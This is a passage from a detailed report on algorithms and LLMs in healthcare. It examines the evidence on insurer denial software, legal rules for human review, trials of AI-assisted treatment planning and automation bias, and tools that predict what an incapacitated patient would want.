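The share of all denials that are wrong is 90% only if unappealed denials are wrong as often as appealed ones. Unappealed denials are probably wrong less often, because patients and doctors have more reason to appeal when their evidence is strong. But some people with strong cases are too ill to appeal and have no relative to do it for them.

The inputs are also questionable. The 0.2% comes from a study of 2021 plans that people bought for themselves on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not of Medicare Advantage plans. The 90% refers to reversals of UnitedHealth's denials, whereas an error rate for nH Predict would compare the days it projected with the days patients needed. A reversal also doesn't always mean the insurer misjudged the case. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) points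 out that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor supplied on appeal.

Better figures narrow the range only slightly. The table counts every reversed denial as wrong and every upheld one as right. Its third row uses *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report on 19 insurers by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG).

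| Denials | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures in the Lokken complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage prior authorisation, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage admissions to skilled nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |
| Traditional Medicare prior authorisation, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

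Insurers refused 12% of requests to admit someone to a skilled nursing facility and later reversed 17.1% of those refusals. That reversal rate is already troubling, since about 2 of every 100 people whose doctors asked for a place were first refused and then approved.

UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of the nursing denials that its members appealed, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Healthcare Dive says this largely drove the overall reversal rate of 95%, since the company received 42% of the appeals. But the other insurers must have reversed about 92% of theirs, so the problem isn't confined to UnitedHealth. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, replied that the inspector general had ignored the reasons for denials, including missing documents.

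To learn how many unappealed denials are wrong, someone has to review a random sample of them. The inspector general came close to this in a 2022 report, which reviewed a random sample of the denials that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers issued in one week of June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. It found that 13% of the denied prior authorisation requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That figure is far below 90%, but it covers all kinds of care and dates from just before UnitedHealth began using nH Predict in July 2019. A similar sample of recent decisions to end nursing stays would be much more useful.

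None of these figures isolates the algorithm's effect. They mostly concern requests for admission, while Lokken and Kell lost coverage partway through a stay. According to the complaint, when the named patients appealed decisions to end a stay, independent reviewers upheld most of those decisions. People who won outright had less reason to sue, so these outcomes don't show how such appeals usually end, but they fit poorly with a 90% success rate.

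naviHealth's record is also ambiguous. It denied 14% of requests for skilled nursing in June 2024, against 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. But it also denied 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation and 73% for long-term hospital care, again more than the others, and UnitedHealth has given the court a sworn statement that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for either. Something besides the algorithm, such as stricter criteria or pressure on staff, probably explains at least part of the difference. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) say that its denial rate for skilled nursing more than doubled in the two years after its parent company bought naviHealth. The purchase may have changed much more than the software, so this doesn't settle the matter either. The senators add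 that employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine recommendations, although the insurers insisted that a human had to make every final denial.

A denial that nobody appeals is final, so the rarity of appeals matters even though appeals can't establish the error rate. Of every 1,000 nursing denials in the inspector general's data, patients appealed about 180 and won about 171, and the other 829 stood. An insurer could grant every appeal it received and still save money on the patients who never appealed. The treating doctor's judgment could change the outcome only for patients who were able to appeal.

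A successful appeal can also come too late. Darlene Buckner, another plaintiff, had triple bypass surgery in November 2023. According to the complaint, UnitedHealthcare refused to pay for rehabilitation or nursing care, and she went home. A hospital case worker's appeal succeeded the next day, but by then she needed a new referral and did not reach the nursing facility for another four days. She says her condition worsened in the meantime, and she was back in hospital within two weeks.

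### Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho

Courts dealt with formulas that limited care before anyone sued over nH Predict. The earlier cases concerned Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which pays for help at home so that disabled people can stay out of institutions. Arkansas used fixed rules to sort people into groups, and Idaho used a formula that officials had fitted to past records; neither system learned from new cases.

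Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas assessed each person and used their own judgment to decide how many hours of help to allow. The state then began feeding the assessment answers into software, which placed each person in a group with a set number of weekly hours. Nurses still asked the questions but could no longer change the result, even if they knew a patient well enough to see that it was wrong. Some people with severe disabilities lost many hours a week, though their condition had not improved. In the dispute that followed, the state acknowledged that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, an error that affected hundreds of people.

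Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from using the system on them. A lower court struck down the rule in 2018 on procedural grounds, because the state had not properly told the public that it was replacing nurses' discretion with a formula. People therefore had no fair chance to object before the rule took effect. The courts did not prohibit using a formula to set someone's hours, and Arkansas adopted a different standardised method in 2019.

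*K.W. v. Armstrong* challenged the formula Idaho used to turn an assessment of each adult with developmental disabilities into an annual budget for care. Many budgets fell in 2011, and when people asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret. A federal judge blocked the cuts, and an appeals court agreed in 2015 that the state's notices probably explained too little for people to challenge the cuts. In 2016 the judge ruled that the budget system violated due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes something away. The judge found that the formula's results were arbitrary because it was too unreliable, and that the state gave people too little help to contest them.

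The Idaho ruling is the more useful precedent for someone who objects to the number an algorithm produces, because the court considered whether the formula worked and whether a person could challenge its result. But constitutional due process generally binds governments, not private insurers, which is one reason so much of the Lokken case depends on a sentence in UnitedHealth's policy documents.

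### What the rules ask of a human reviewer

Medicare's rules for private plans come closest to addressing the practice that the Lokken plaintiffs describe. When deciding whether care is medically necessary, an insurer must consider the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, issued guidance saying that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay but may not end post-acute care on that prediction alone without reassessing the patient's condition. Since 2024, these plans have also had to follow traditional Medicare's coverage criteria where those exist, but most of the denials in the Lokken complaint came before then.

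States have written their own laws, which differ in how far they limit the software and what they expect of the person.

| Rule | What it demands | How a nominal review could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | The insurer considers the individual patient's history and notes, and a physician or other suitable professional reviews a denial | The reviewer opens the notes but looks only for reasons to support the projected date |
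| California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | A licensed clinician decides medical necessity after considering the treating provider's recommendation, and the software may not rely solely on group data | The software adds a few details about the patient to what is still mainly a group forecast, and the clinician agrees |
| Texas's SB 815, in force since September 2025 | No automated system may make a denial, "wholly or partly" | The software flags a case and the reviewer adopts its conclusion as their own |
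| Arizona's HB 2175, in force since mid-2026 | A medical director reviews each denial personally and does not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation | The director reads only a summary that the same software wrote |
| Medicare's WISeR model, running since January 2026 | A licensed clinician confirms each denial that the software recommends | The clinician confirms quickly, and the company gains from the denial |

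Nebraska's law, which took effect in 2026, bars only denials for which an algorithm is the "sole basis", so a doctor's brief agreement could supply a second basis. Texas's law is stricter because it bars software from "wholly or partly" making a denial, but it leaves room for argument about when software has partly made a decision that a person signed. California's law describes most fully what the clinician must consider and requires insurers to open their tools to inspection by regulators. Even so, a clinician can consider a treating doctor's recommendation and reject it every time, and automation bias could produce that result without any instruction from the insurer.

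The state laws also leave out many of the patients in this section. Tunheim held that Medicare's rules override the California, Minnesota and Oregon laws that the Lokken plaintiffs relied on, which broadly required insurers to evaluate claims promptly and individually. Medicare's rules would probably override SB 1120 for Medicare Advantage plans too. It is therefore mainly up to CMS to enforce those plans' duty to consider a member's individual circumstances. Federal law also exempts most self-funded employer plans from state insurance rules.

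CMS is testing AI-assisted review in traditional Medicare, which has required little prior authorisation until now. The test, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR), covers selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, including skin substitutes for chronic wounds, implanted nerve stimulators and some procedures for joint and back pain. CMS regards these services as vulnerable to fraud and waste. Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS pays them a share of what Medicare saves, adjusted for the quality of their work. But a clinician who rejects the software's recommendation to deny a request reduces the savings from which the company earns its fee.

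None of the rules in the table sets a minimum time for a review. Denying a claim every second, as the Cigna plaintiffs allege happened, would be hard to reconcile with any of them. But a doctor who spent three minutes on each file and always agreed with the software could probably satisfy most of them on paper. To detect this, a regulator would need to know how often the doctor disagreed with the software.

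## AI-drafted treatment plans and clinical judgment

An insurer's algorithm usually acts on a care plan that a doctor and patient have already agreed on, whereas an LLM can draft the plan's treatments before they have discussed them. Even if the draft is better than what the doctor would have written alone, it may not suit the patient.

### One diagnosis, two plans

A biopsy or the later course of an illness can often show whether a diagnosis was right. A treatment plan also depends on what the patient values and can manage, so two people with the same diagnosis can reasonably choose different plans.

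In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems* (2026), Andrew Parsons, a doctor at the University of Virginia, gives the example of two 68-year-old men, Marcus and Tomas, who each have a slow-growing tumour confined to the prostate. They can have surgery or radiation now, which may cause incontinence and affect their sex lives, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. Parsons cites a 15-year study in which fewer than 3 in 100 men died of the cancer whichever they chose, though it was about twice as likely to spread in those who chose monitoring. Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer in his body, so he chooses treatment. Tomas chooses monitoring because he has advanced heart failure, which threatens him more than the tumour does, and because he saw what radiation did to a friend.

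A program that gave both men the same recommendation would be wrong for one of them, even if its statistics were perfect. It could do better by using their records, which show Tomas's heart failure. But the records probably don't mention Marcus's dread of waiting, so the program would need that information from him or from a doctor who knows him.

### Evidence that AI improves plans

The main trial of AI help with treatment decisions is *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), which a Stanford-led team published in *Nature Medicine*. Between November 2023 and April 2024, 92 doctors worked through up to five written cases based on real patients. The team randomly assigned half of them to use GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources and half to use only the usual sources. It also tested GPT-4 alone on the cases. Later in 2024, a team that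 included several of the same researchers tested a newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, on the same cases.

| Who answered | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with usual sources | 35.7% | 34% |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 43.0% | 41% |
| GPT-4 alone | 43.7% | 42% |
| o1-preview alone | Not reported | 89% |

GPT-4 raised the doctors' scores by 6.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2). In an earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) explain that expert panels gave points for every answer they considered reasonable, so a score as low as 40% is neither a pass nor a fail. Doctors lost no points for wrong answers, which favoured those who wrote more. Adjusting for response length reduced GPT-4's benefit to 3.7 points.

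Patients' preferences were a small part of the marking. The trial's supplementary material includes the marking scheme for one case, a 72-year-old woman who develops an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery. The doctor has to decide whether to recommend a blood thinner, which would make a stroke less likely but bleeding more likely. The doctor earns 2 of the 23 points for saying that the decision depends on her preference or tolerance of risk, and another 2 for recommending the blood thinner. The doctors had no patient to ask, and one who advised against the drug because such a woman might fear bleeding more than a stroke would have lost points.

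GPT-4's sample answer to this case lists the patient's stroke risk, her bleeding risk and the pattern of her heartbeat, but not what she wants. It also refers to her mild kidney disease, which the case never mentions. The scoring scheme did not penalize GPT-4 for inventing this illness.

The investigators noticed that doctors using GPT-4 more often expressed empathy for patients in difficult situations. They suggest that consulting the chatbot made doctors pause and consider the patient, and those doctors spent about two minutes longer on each case. If this is right, an AI system can add to a doctor's judgment even when its own answer overlooks the patient's wishes. But the investigators based their impression of greater empathy on reading the answers, and the trial did not set out to measure it.

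The o1-preview result comes from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. Longer answers probably don't explain the model's adjusted lead of 48 points over doctors with usual sources. In the Stanford-led trial, each extra 100 characters was associated with about 0.3 more points, so length alone would explain the lead only if the model wrote about 16,000 more characters per case. However, the comparison rests on only five cases, and different graders marked the doctors and o1-preview.

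The same paper reports a test of diagnosis using the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. With only the information available on arrival, OpenAI's o1 found the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for two experienced doctors. With the information available at admission, o1 scored 81.6% and the doctors scored 78.9% and 69.7%. Both o1 models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

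A doctor with access to a strong model may still gain little from it. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an earlier randomised trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why GPT-4 helped the doctors so little, but they may have asked it the wrong questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

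The best evidence from real clinics comes from Kenya, where Penda Health built a tool called AI Consult into its medical records. GPT-4o reads the clinician's note during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red alert if it finds a problem with the diagnosis or treatment. According to epocrates, clinicians chose which advice to adopt, and patients never saw the tool. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had led her to refer a child she would otherwise have sent home, and a specialist confirmed the diagnosis. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the tool, clinicians who used it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

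Fewer errors didn't clearly lead to healthier patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports a trial of 9,691 patients between April and July 2025, in which researchers randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without an AI tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the confidence interval was 0.55 to 1.08, so it may have made no difference. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that the tool improved clinicians' notes and recommendations. Most primary care patients recover whatever treatment they are given, so even a real improvement would be hard to detect within two weeks.

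### What doctors do with wrong advice

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors in Pakistan would notice when an LLM was wrong (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

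Doctors who got the altered advice scored an average of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the rest. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, the first group scored about 28 points lower on those cases. Using the advice was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

The drop overstates how far bad advice misled the doctors, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group working without AI. Even a doctor who caught every planted error would have lacked the good advice that the other group received on those cases. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether the course helped.

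A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), gave 72 doctors with AI training recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other LLMs. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the researchers had inserted the errors, which may have made them easy for other models to catch. Different LLMs may naturally make many of the same mistakes, and a doctor who has learned to trust the traffic light could be even less likely to question a wrong answer marked green.

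Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experienced specialists too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products, and no patient depended on the answers, so accuracy may drop much less in a clinic.

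Doctors may defer to people in the same way. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI system or a human expert. But a flaw in one LLM can affect every clinic that uses it, while a senior colleague advises a few doctors at a time.

Evidence from practice is more mixed. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026) reviewed 1,469 visits to 16 Kenyan clinics between July and September 2024, when the clinics were using an LLM tool built into their records. The reviewing doctors judged its advice actively harmful in 115 visits, and 67 of those harmful recommendations appeared in the final record, though some may have matched what the clinician had already planned. The tool also led clinicians to remove a risk from their own first draft in 118 visits.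 Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, so they were not accepting all of its advice.

The Chinese trial of the history-taking chatbot PreA checked specialists' notes for signs of deference to the chatbot. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports that a classifier did barely better than chance at identifying which notes came from doctors who had received PreA's report, and that treatment plans didn't differ significantly either. Doctors who copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale would probably have left a detectable pattern. But deference would have been undetectable if PreA mostly suggested what the specialists would have done anyway.

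Some doctors say they guard against being swayed by AI. GP trainees in Germany typically told interviewers that they form their own view before consulting an LLM, according to *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026). One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The experiments suggest that doctors don't always avoid being swayed, even if they intend to.

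Clinicians can also harm patients by deferring too little to AI. Medical Economics reports that about 75% of studies on the subject have found that people distrust and override algorithms even after learning that the algorithms are more accurate, and that highly trained experts do so most. Researchers have built several AI systems that recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that none has entered practice because of concerns about bias and because the recommendations fit poorly with how experts decide.

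### Whether doctors lose skill

A doctor who relies on AI for long enough might become less able to notice its mistakes. The main evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. At the end of 2021, four centres introduced software that highlights possible polyps on the screen, but they continued to do some examinations without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the change with those from the three months after.

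Before the software was introduced, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The difference of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The doctors may have got used to waiting for the software to highlight a polyp. But the study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the workload may have changed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the effect lasts. A doctor who searches less carefully on days without the software may not have lost any skill, and might recover quickly if the clinic stopped using it. Researchers could separate lost skill from reduced effort by testing the same doctors on recorded examinations and telling them that no software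 would help.

Patients may still be better off overall. In a randomised trial of 685 people, similar software raised the share with a detected adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. This gain could outweigh a decline in unassisted detection if the software is always available and usually right. The decline matters more when the software fails, because only the doctor can then find what it missed.

The figures from the Polish colonoscopy study don't apply directly to treatment plans. Finding a polyp is a visual task that an endoscopist repeats many times a week, while planning treatment involves knowledge, judgment and talking to patients. A doctor who always starts from an LLM's draft might get out of practice at thinking of alternatives, but the study didn't test that.

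### Values inside a ranking

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall argued in *Computer knows best?* (2019) that choosing the criterion by which a system ranks treatments is a value judgment. Her example was IBM's Watson for Oncology, since discontinued, which sorted cancer treatments into options to recommend, consider or avoid. To rank treatments by expected survival is to assume that patients care most about living longer. Many do, but some would give up a few months of life to avoid weeks in hospital.

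Invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that treatment A gives a patient 20 more months on average, 6 of them in hospital, and treatment B gives 17 months, 1 of them in hospital. Let *w* be the share of a month's value that the patient loses by spending it in hospital, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The two treatments are then worth:

A: 20 − 6*w*

B: 17 − *w*

A and B are equal when *w* is 0.6. A patient who would lose less than that should prefer A, and one who would lose more should prefer B. A system that ranks by survival alone sets *w* to 0 for everyone. More survival data would make the 20 and the 17 more accurate but would not help estimate *w*.

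McDougall worries that this judgment can be fixed and hidden. Doctors might then unintentionally return to an older, paternalistic style of medicine, because the ranking looks like a purely medical finding. A doctor who sees A at the top of the list may present it as the best treatment and never ask the patient about hospital.

Doctors have values, and clinical guidelines often put survival first too. A surgeon may favour surgery for reasons that have little to do with the patient, but the patient can ask why or see another surgeon who thinks differently. If every hospital in a region uses the same AI ranking, a second doctor may start from the same assumption as the first.

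McDougall wants to make such systems "value-flexible" rather than have doctors avoid them. The ranking would then change with the patient's own goals. Software could prompt patients for those goals before recommending anything, and might do so more reliably than a busy doctor.

A 2021 randomised trial by Prakash Jayakumar and colleagues gives this idea some support. It involved 129 people with knee osteoarthritis at a clinic in Texas who were considering treatment, including knee replacement. One group used a decision aid that explained the options, recorded their preferences and used machine learning to estimate how much a new knee would help them. The other group received only educational material. People who used the aid scored about 20 percentage points higher on a measure of decision quality and reported more shared decision-making. Their consultations weren't significantly longer, and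 their rate of surgery didn't differ significantly from the other group's.

The aid informed a conversation and did not provide the surgeon with a finished plan. Because the same group received both the preference questions and the predictions, the trial can't show which of them helped, and a paper questionnaire might have helped as much. The prediction model also predates the LLMs that now draft treatment plans.

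Newer trials have mostly not tested whether an LLM that asks about a patient's values produces a plan that the patient would choose. The Kenyan trial measured treatment failure, patients in PreA's trial reported how easy it was to communicate with the specialist, and the patients in Boston never saw AMIE's plans.

Asking first also has limits. Many people don't know how they feel about a treatment until someone has explained it, and their answer may change after a night's sleep or a talk with their family. Tomas can rate his fear of side effects from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire, but he can't say that he is thinking of his friend unless there is room to explain. An LLM could ask a follow-up question, but it would still have to turn his answer into a recommendation, and his doctor would need to see how it did that to check whether it had interpreted his answer correctly.

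### When the draft becomes the plan

A draft becomes the plan when nobody with the power to change it considers doing so. Doctors in the Stanford-led trial averaged 13 minutes per case with GPT-4, with no other patients waiting, whereas specialists in the PreA trial saw patients for three to four and a half minutes. If using an LLM carefully takes two extra minutes per patient, as it did in the Stanford-led trial, a doctor who sees 20 patients needs another 40 minutes a day. That is about three times what AI scribes saved clinicians in the *JAMA* study of five health systems. Newer tools may be faster to consult, but reading a plan and comparing it with the patient's situation still takes time.

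Treatment plans are also harder to check than many other AI outputs. An endoscopist can tell within seconds whether a highlighted polyp is real. Sánchez suggests that checking an LLM's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, and this probably applies to plans too. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites research in which people deferred more as an output became harder to verify.

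It also matters whose plan takes effect if the doctor changes nothing. In Kenya, clinicians wrote their own notes and had to edit them to adopt the software's advice. When they left their notes unchanged, as they did in 62% of the visits reviewed, their own plans stood. A hospital could instead have an LLM fill in the prescriptions and referrals for the doctor to sign. If the doctor then signed without making changes, the software's plan would take effect.

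Disagreeing with the software can also carry a legal risk. Sánchez points out that a doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may be liable for the mistake, while one who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for ignoring available information. Courts have had little chance to settle this. In September 2026, the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol reported that the body handling negligence claims for the NHS in England had received its first claims identifying AI as a possible factor. If a hospital makes doctors explain only their departures from the software, accepting the draft will be easier even when they have doubts. Sánchez, following Sokol, proposes that doctors record their reasons whether they accept or reject it.

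Suppose the software drafts a referral for radiation for Tomas, and his doctor has ten minutes. She may not have time to check the software's survival estimates, and she might not improve on them if the model is as good as recent tests suggest. But she can ask Tomas what he thinks of radiation, and his answer is enough reason to change the referral. If she signs without asking, the draft has displaced his wishes as well as her judgment, and he may never know that monitoring was an option.

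## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

Tomas could tell his doctor what he thought of radiation, but many patients are unconscious or too confused to answer when a decision is due. About a quarter to a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide for themselves when doctors need an answer, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026). David Wendler, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, estimates that someone other than the patient makes over 75% of end-of-life decisions, according to a 2024 article by Stacey Kusterbeck. To help the people who have to decide, researchers have proposed preference predictors, models that estimate what treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen.

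### What relatives have to guess

Brian Earp and colleagues open *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024) with a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. Her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

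In many countries, relatives who decide for a patient are expected, under the law or medical ethics, to use substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have if she were able. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) separates this into a factual question about what she would have chosen and a moral claim that others should choose the same. If nobody knows anything about her values, the usual fallback is to do what would be best for her.

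An advance directive could have spared the family the guesswork. In this document, people who can still decide for themselves state what treatment they would want later, or who should decide for them. Funer and Hempeler cite a study in which about one in three US adults had completed one. Many directives are also too vague for the decision at hand, and staff can't always find them. The health system of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) warns that patients often get care that conflicts with their goals when staff can't find their planning records in a crisis.

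Relatives often guess wrong about what a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes a review of 16 studies in which patients said what they would want in imagined situations, such as a coma after a stroke, and relatives or other surrogates separately predicted their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question.

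### Three ways to build a predictor

The oldest design uses demographic data. Annette Rid and Wendler proposed in 2014 that researchers survey thousands of people about their circumstances and the treatments they would want in imagined situations. A statistical model would then relate people's characteristics to their choices. Suppose a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer gets a chest infection and can't say whether she wants intensive care. Doctors would enter her details, and the model would use the answers of similar people to estimate how likely she is to want it.

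Critics object that predicting a patient's wishes from those of similar people treats her as a typical member of a group. She may be the same age and religion as people who would refuse intensive care, yet want it because her first grandchild is due next month.

Earp and colleagues designed their personalised predictor partly to meet this objection. Developers would fine-tune an LLM on the patient's emails, blog posts, social media activity and health records, ideally with permission given in advance. This further training would make the model's output more like what the patient would write. When the patient could no longer decide, a doctor would describe the situation to the model and ask what the patient would want. Earp and colleagues call the model a "digital psychological twin". They also suggest versions trained on other material, including patients' answers to questions about treatment.

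In a third design, people reason through medical dilemmas while they are well, so the predictor doesn't have to rely on whatever they happened to write. The National University of Singapore's medical school is developing one such tool, described in its *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*. Because a person's choices may vary with the circumstances, an LLM takes them through a series of scenarios and records how much weight they give to a longer life, comfort, independence and the burden on others. It then applies these priorities to a new case and suggests a treatment, showing which values led to the suggestion and where the person's answers conflict.

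### What the tests found

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the largest test, used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic data, a second used information likely to be in a health record, and a third added more detail about personal preferences. All three were trained on survey answers, and none was an LLM fine-tuned on people's writings. The models' developers include Starke and Jox, who had earlier criticised the personalised predictor.

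All three models predicted people's answers more accurately than the people's partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds of training on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest. This is only slightly above the 68% in the earlier review, but that review covered different people and many treatments besides resuscitation, so the comparison with partners in the same survey is more informative.

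At that accuracy, the model would be wrong about 29 of every 100 people. An accuracy figure counts both kinds of mistake equally, but their consequences differ. A person who wanted resuscitation and doesn't get it will die, while one who is resuscitated unwillingly may survive to refuse further treatment. Accuracy also depends on how many people hold each preference. If 65% of people wanted resuscitation, a program that answered "yes" for everyone would be right 65% of the time without using any information about them.

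LLMs have had similar results in a more artificial test. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, GPT-4, since replaced by newer models, predicted 70.5% of the choices of 50 synthetic patients built from real choice data. With five sample answers per patient, its accuracy was 53%. This rose to 64% with ten and then levelled off. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, note that earlier results of about 70% concerned average choices, which left it unclear whether LLMs could predict the choices of individuals whose preferences differ from the average.

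An August 2026 predictor trained on dilemmas scored 81.7% in a study of 12 pairs of people. The score must be an average over more than 12 answers, since 9 correct out of 12 would be 75% and 10 would be 83.3%. How much we can learn from those answers depends on how independent they are of one another.

Suppose 12 people each made five choices and the predictor got 49 of the 60 right, or 81.7%. If all 60 results were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 89%. But if the predictor is wrong about how much a man fears being on a ventilator, it will probably get several of his choices wrong. At the extreme, it would get all five of a person's choices right or all five wrong. The study would then have only about 12 independent observations, and the interval would be roughly 53% to 95%, which easily includes the 68% that relatives achieve.

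A study of this size can show that people are able to complete the dilemmas and that the method is worth testing further, but not that the predictor is better than a relative, because one or two unusual families could change the result. It also can't show how well the tool would work for people who are older, sicker or less willing to discuss death than the volunteers.

NUS Medicine reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. If participants made their choices before seeing the prototype's suggestions, the figure measures how well the prototype predicted them. If they saw the suggestions first, some of the agreement could be due to automation bias.

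### An imagined illness and a real one

All these tests use choices about imagined situations. A healthy woman may say that she would never accept a ventilator, then accept one when she would otherwise die that night. Another may ask for every possible treatment, then change her mind after a week in intensive care. A predictor could predict both women's questionnaire answers perfectly and still be wrong about what they would want in hospital.

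Even someone who is already ill can change a firmly stated decision. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure whose refusal of a transplant attracted wide attention in 2008. She later accepted one and said at 18 that she was glad she had changed her mind. A model trained on her earlier statements would probably have predicted another refusal.

The 68% figure for relatives has the same weakness, so the comparison between relatives and software may still be fair, but it measures how well they predict answers to a questionnaire. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could make predictions from older data, then ask these patients about their wishes shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover. This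 would be a much better test, although a serious illness can change what people value, so survivors' answers may differ from those they would have given while ill.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that even a predictor that is often right has little to offer. The personalised predictor is meant to match what the patient would have chosen, and to do so on the basis of the patient's own values, because otherwise it has no advantage over demographic prediction. Marchegiani argues that it can do both only if the patient's writings contain evidence that bears on the decision.

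Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash. With life support she might survive, but she would be completely paralysed. A month earlier, she wrote to a close friend that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A model trained on her messages might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But the model is unnecessary, because her family could read the message themselves. They would also see that it was recent and part of a serious conversation. Fine-tuning discards that context, so relying on the model would leave them knowing less.

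If Alice had never written about illness, religion or death, the predictor would still give an answer, but it would fill the gap with patterns from the general text on which the LLM was first trained. The answer might therefore reflect values she never held, much as a treatment ranking can reflect an assumption that everyone puts survival first. Her family could easily mistake the answer for something drawn from her own messages, especially if it imitated her style.

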